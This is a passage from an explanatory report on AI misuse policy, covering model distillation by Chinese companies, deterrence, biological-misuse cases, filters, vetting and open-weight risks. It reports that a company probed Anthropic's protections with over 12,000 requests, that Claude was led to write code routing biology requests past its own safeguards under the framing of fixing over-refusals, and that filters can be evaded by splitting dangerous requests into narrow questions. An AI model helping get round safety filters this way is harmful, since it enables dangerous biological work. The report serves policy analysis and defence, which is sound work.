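The comparison is only suggestive, because Alibaba and Zhipu are different companies and wanted different things. Zhipu wanted hacking skills, which a provider can restrict without affecting most customers, although this wrongly blocks some requests from security professionals. Alibaba wanted Claude's general reasoning, which a provider can't withhold without also withholding what honest customers pay for. The provider can still make copying less rewarding. For instance, Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful than the full text for training another model.

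Companies can also learn from being blocked. One tried more than 12,000 requests to find out which would get past Anthropic's protections. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

Zhipu's switch is also a case of displacement. It did not abandon its plan, and it used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers it was collecting from the other American company. The benefit of blocking one model is therefore

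harm averted = harm from copying that model − harm from copying the best one still available

Suppose, using invented figures, that a copy of Fable would do $100 million of harm and a copy of the next best available model would do $70 million. Blocking access to Fable then prevents only $30 million of harm, and a different company becomes the victim. If the other providers had equally strong safeguards, Zhipu would have had less to gain by switching.

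### The accused companies and the accuser

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and it did not reply to Chen and Zhang of the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later.

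The Chinese government has answered more directly. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said that the American accusations lacked evidence and had no legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The statement followed accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model and doesn't address Anthropic's September figures, which were published later. The claim about American companies would not excuse false accounts or stolen card details, but it does weaken the argument that copying is wrong in itself.

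Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which is the injured party and has a commercial interest in the outcome. The company was planning to go public when it released the September report (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, connects the dispute to whether the company can defend its lead over Chinese rivals. The story about Zhipu is also good publicity for Fable's safeguards. Critics can also point out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026).

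Anthropic has an interest in making these accusations, but it may still be right. Its account includes dates, numbers of accounts and descriptions of how each company worked. The Next Web reports that a US intelligence advisory also named six Chinese firms. That advisory may rest partly on information from American AI companies. Outsiders can't inspect the logs, and only Anthropic can explain how it linked accounts with false names to a particular company. The claim about why Zhipu's employees switched models is especially hard to check.

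### What could still deter a rival company?

Account bans do little harm to a company like Alibaba, but trade sanctions could threaten its sales abroad, its New York share listing, and its access to foreign suppliers.

Under Becker's condition, the threat would have to be large. If copying saves a company $100 million and it sees a 5% chance of sanctions, the sanctions must cost it more than $2 billion to deter it. At a 50% chance, the threshold falls to $200 million. A government can make sanctions more likely by deciding beforehand what evidence it needs and what it will do. In June, the United States had no such policy, because its export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, according to Osmonbekov. In July, American officials were threatening investigations and sanctions.

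Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. The Chinese ministry said that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to open Chinese models, and it promised to take "all measures necessary" to defend China's interests. These harms make the threat of sanctions less believable. They lower *y*, the defender's gain from punishing the right company, so the American government would want stronger evidence before acting.

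A lawsuit is a narrower threat. Copying a model through fraudulent accounts breaks Anthropic's terms of service, and an American court has more power over a company with American business than over the man in Iran whom Microsoft sued. But Anthropic would have to prove who controlled the accounts, and might have to reveal how its detection works. Prosecutors who charge foreign hackers face the same difficulty, because secret intelligence is often unusable in court, as Hinck and Maurer point out. Damages might also come long after the copied model had reached the market.

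The companies' own customers may have the best reason to punish them. Among the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude, Anthropic found surveillance footage of one person, from a user it believes was probably connected with the Chinese military. DeepSeek's traffic contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Neither user is likely to have agreed to send this material to an American company. Businesses that relied on these models could leave, and the Chinese authorities might take such a leak more seriously than a complaint from Anthropic. There is no evidence yet that either has happened. The threat can deter only if customers believe Anthropic, and only companies that expose their customers' data.

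A company that buys its training material from a reseller is harder to act against, because it may never have an Anthropic account. Anthropic can ban the reseller, but the saved conversations remain for sale. Anthropic can also make future conversations less useful for training, or help a government trace the buyer.

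## Which harms must be blocked in advance?

Alibaba's copying of Claude went on for months, so Anthropic could respond while it was happening. Other misuse does most of its damage in a single act. If that act is harmful enough or fast enough, a provider can't rely on catching people afterwards, even if the fear of being caught deters nearly everyone.

### Why deterring most people may not be enough

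Suppose that 10,000 people a year plan a fraud with a chatbot's help, and ten plan to release a dangerous pathogen. The provider deters or stops the same share of each group. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everyone else succeeds and that one person's success doesn't affect another's.

| Share deterred or stopped | Successful frauds | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 65% |
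| 95% | 500 | 40% |
| 99% | 100 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1% |

At 95% deterrence, 500 frauds still succeed. If each victim loses $2,000, the total loss is $1 million. Banks can refund some of that, and victims' complaints help the provider find what it missed. The same deterrence rate leaves a 40% chance that someone releases a pathogen within the year. Refunds can't undo a pandemic, and the harm is too great to accept for the sake of learning how to prevent the next one. Even the hospital's warning email, which worked unusually well, cut the share of repeat offenders by 95%, not 99.9%.

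Most people who tried to make such a weapon would probably fail for other reasons. If the provider caught 95% of them and only one in ten of the rest succeeded, the chance of a release would fall from 40% to about 5%. That is still very high for an event that could kill millions.

The ten people in this example are also harder to deter than the fraudsters. Some may expect to die in the attack, and others may work for a government that protects them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active programmes to develop biological and chemical weapons.

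### How much time there is to step in

Detection can still prevent the harm if someone acts on it quickly enough. Interdiction is possible when

time from the first visible sign to the harm > time to notice + time to review + time to act

Hackers can do serious damage before anyone reviews a flagged conversation. In one case that Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, the attackers started with a single stolen access code and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. A ban after a review the next morning would have come too late. Software can react within seconds, but if it cuts users off without a human check, the provider is blocking them and must accept the false alarms that blocking involves.

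A biological attack usually takes longer, because an attacker who has a design still has to get materials, make the pathogen and release it. Suppose he orders custom-made DNA, which takes 14 days to arrive. If the AI provider needs three days to notice and review his requests, and the police need another four to find him, they will find him a week before the DNA arrives.

The DNA supplier can also check, before shipping an order, whether the sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives such screening as an example of a useful defence. It works even if the customer designed the sequence with an open-weight model that no provider could monitor. But a customer can avoid it by ordering from a supplier that doesn't screen, and it doesn't stop someone who already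 has the pathogen in a laboratory freezer.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic withholds their names, countries and institutions, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. Most were in places where the company doesn't offer Claude.

In May, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. The blocked request led Anthropic to a covert platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform was running again within days of a ban.

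The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, the developer tested the platform with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any still reached Claude. Claude had written much of this code, because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its results, which now emphasised the functions the virus had lost rather than those it had gained.

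The filter therefore did more than the ban. It stopped Claude from helping the researchers with the openly dangerous request, while the ban delayed them by a few days. But like Zhipu's engineers, they could take the request to another company's model.

Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Related viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but don't yet spread easily between people. Filters on the stronger Claude models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help, and much less of it than a stronger model could have. But Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, and outsiders can't check the estimate. The laboratory probably already had samples of the virus, so screening DNA orders might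 not have delayed the work.

In the other three cases, the filters let the work through. In about an hour, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application about relatives of the smallpox virus. The stated goal was to learn how to weaken these viruses, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen them. A reviewer reading the conversation the next day would have found the application already finished.

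The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes such as new painkillers. The same methods could produce poisons, and one researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known weapons, so experts studying new molecules mostly didn't trigger them.

### Why Anthropic wants to vet biologists

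A stricter filter would have stopped the research that turned a snake venom into captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, because the venom makes blood pressure collapse. It would also have stopped a good deal of other useful medicine. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the germ it protects against. As with the question about hacking a network, the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose.

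Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is to restrict them to trusted users. It would keep filters for the most dangerous material, look at who the user is and where they work, and retain data so it can spot misuse later.

The five cases are good evidence that filters can't detect intent, but they don't show that vetting can. Several of these scientists worked at real institutions. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Those researchers could have passed an identity check and answered every question about their purpose honestly. A provider therefore has to judge the institution as well as the person, which is difficult if a government is hiding what the institution does.

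The scale of the problem is also uncertain. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

### How providers combine blocking and review

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Fable 5, released in June, uses classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to a weaker model. These classifiers don't cover fraud, so Anthropic has to handle it with ordinary safeguards such as monitoring and bans. This fits fraud's lower severity, since missing a few cases is tolerable.

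Blocking also makes detection easier. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. It aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive to find that it can notice the attempts before anyone uses them on a large scale. For this reason, it keeps 30 days of records even though it blocks requests as they arrive. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

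Anthropic at first knowingly blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August, it introduced a filter that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and schoolwork. Fable 5.1, released in September, could also look for flaws in software, but not write code to exploit them.

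Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Professionals who need more than Fable allows can apply for access to Mythos.

| Request | Anyone using Fable 5.1 | Vetted user of Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a medical test result | Fable answers | Mythos answers |
| Find a flaw in software | Fable answers | Mythos answers |
| Write an exploit for the flaw | A weaker model takes over | Mythos can help approved security teams |
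| Professional virology or drug design | A weaker model takes over | Mythos can help approved life scientists |

When a life scientist is approved, only the biology safeguards are loosened, and the cybersecurity safeguards still apply to her. Access also varies within a field. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access in October, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work.

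OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology. Vetted organisations can use its main models for research, but access to GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, requires a separate application. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to describe their organisation and planned work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company considers biosafety and security controls before granting access.

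Vetting doesn't replace monitoring, because an employee of an approved company can still misuse the model or have her login details stolen. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, some approved security customers who already had zero data retention can keep it until Anthropic's system for monitoring records in a customer's own cloud is available to them. Until then, Anthropic can't search these customers' past requests to its strongest hacking model, so a mistake in vetting could be harder to discover.

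### Tying abilities to credentials

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a more general version of trusted access. Its example is a question about which features of a virus's surface are recognised by human antibodies. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape those antibodies.

Under his proposal, experts would first sort knowledge into categories by risk. Anyone could read basic biology. A user who wanted common gene-editing methods would have to prove their identity, and one who asked about viral surfaces would need a biosafety certificate. Software would categorize each answer the model produced and check whether the user had the right credentials. If not, the system would refuse and explain which credential was missing. In doubtful cases, it could keep a more detailed log and review the answer before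 showing it.

This would make it harder to get past a filter by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. At present, a filter may block "how do I make this virus escape the immune system?" but allow answers to ten narrower questions that together reveal the same thing. If those ten questions also required a certificate, rewording the request would not be enough to get the answers.

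Credentials can deter people as well as exclude them. Wybitul notes that an identity check costs less than $2 per user and leaves a trail that investigators can follow after an incident. A certified virologist also has a career to lose, as did the hospital employees who stopped looking at patients' records.

He estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. For comparison, one existing type of filter wrongly refuses about 0.5%. But the burden would be uneven, since most people would never notice the system, while a virologist might encounter it all day.

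Wybitul argues that credentials can't leave honest users worse off if a provider asks for them only where it would otherwise refuse. A biologist could accept the refusal, as she does now, or get verified. He thinks the checks could be strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries". That would work very well against most crimes, but when the potential harm is a pandemic, the provider also has to worry about the few who remain, who might steal a credential or hold a genuine one.

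A database that links people's names to sensitive questions could also leak, and some countries don't issue the certificates that the system would require. Wybitul suggests letting staff approve researchers from those countries individually. Nobody has tested his design, so it is unclear how often the software would put an answer in the wrong category.

Restricting a model by user at short notice can mean cutting off every user, as happened in June. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The technology news site DIGIT reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took immediate effect. If Anthropic had already verified its users' nationality, it might have been able to keep serving Americans. The government later lifted the order.

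### Open-weight models

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within days because it controlled the servers the model ran on. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, and anyone who has downloaded the model can remove its safeguards. The developer therefore has to deal with dangerous abilities before release, either by withholding the model or making sure it never learns them.

A developer can take the second approach by removing dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, from the training data, but this may not remove much of the ability. Suppose an old model scores 30% on a hacking test and its successor would score 90% without filtering. If filtering lowers the successor's score to 80%, it removes only a sixth of the gain, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

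Filtering could have such a small effect because hacking draws on general programming skill, which developers want to keep. It might work better for knowledge that a model can't easily infer, such as unpublished laboratory experience. Test scores are only a rough guide to harm, though, because losing one crucial skill could reduce harm more than the average score suggests. Anyone who has the removed material can also train the downloaded model on it.

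Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning. Wybitul points to research showing that many of these methods hide knowledge rather than erase it, so someone with the weights might be able to recover it. A provider that keeps its model behind filters would still have other defences if unlearning failed, but the failure could be permanent for an open-weight model.

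### The cost to honest researchers

Blocking biology questions can delay treatments as well as weapons. Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped its own experts do parts of their drug design work about ten times as fast. If that is true, being unable to use the model is a serious loss for a scientist and possibly a greater one for patients. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and OpenAI says its standard safeguards can cause some researchers "high friction".

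Both companies hope that vetted access will solve this, but it favours large institutions. OpenAI limits its special access programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it offered the model only to a set of American organisations, though it planned to add others. A small laboratory in a country with a new outbreak may need the model more than a large American company does but be less likely to get it.

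The burden on legitimate users is easier to justify if it shrinks over time and if blocked users still get a useful answer. Anthropic's filters have become more precise, and blocked questions usually go to a weaker model instead of being refused. Neither helps a virologist whose question needs the strongest model. Whether blocking her is justified depends on the size of the possible harm. A 1% chance of stopping a pandemic might justify delaying her work, though the same chance of stopping a fraud wouldn't.

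### Does restriction only buy time?

Even a perfect filter on the best model protects people only until other models catch up. Toner points out that the first model to reach a given level of ability may be extremely expensive, but that matching it soon becomes much cheaper. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip just a couple of years later.

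She asks readers to imagine that bombs needed less uranium every year. At first, governments could guard a few large stockpiles. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough garden, because soil contains traces of uranium. Keeping a fixed level of AI ability away from terrorists forever would likewise require more and more surveillance and work less and less well.

Toner suggests treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare. Power grid operators could repair their software before attackers get equally good tools. Governments could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses.

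These defences make society more resilient, and in the test for remaining harm they reduce the harm per act. If better monitoring and stockpiled masks halve deaths from an outbreak, they do so whether the attacker used Claude, a downloaded model or no AI at all. A filter on Claude affects only attackers who would have used Claude.

Toner argues against permanent restriction, but she supports keeping the most advanced models private for a while because this lengthens the buffer. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, when it gave its first Mythos model only to organisations that defend important software. General users got a version with safeguards two months later. Two months is enough to fix many flaws in a web browser, but probably not in the older equipment that runs a hospital or a water plant.

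The buffer may also be too short for biology. Toner accepts that attacks could still cause enormous damage if AI advances very quickly or defences prove hard to build. She also says her list of defences is a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field. A company can switch on a crude filter long before a government can build a vaccine factory, so for the next few years filters and vetting may have to provide much of the protection that resilience could provide later.
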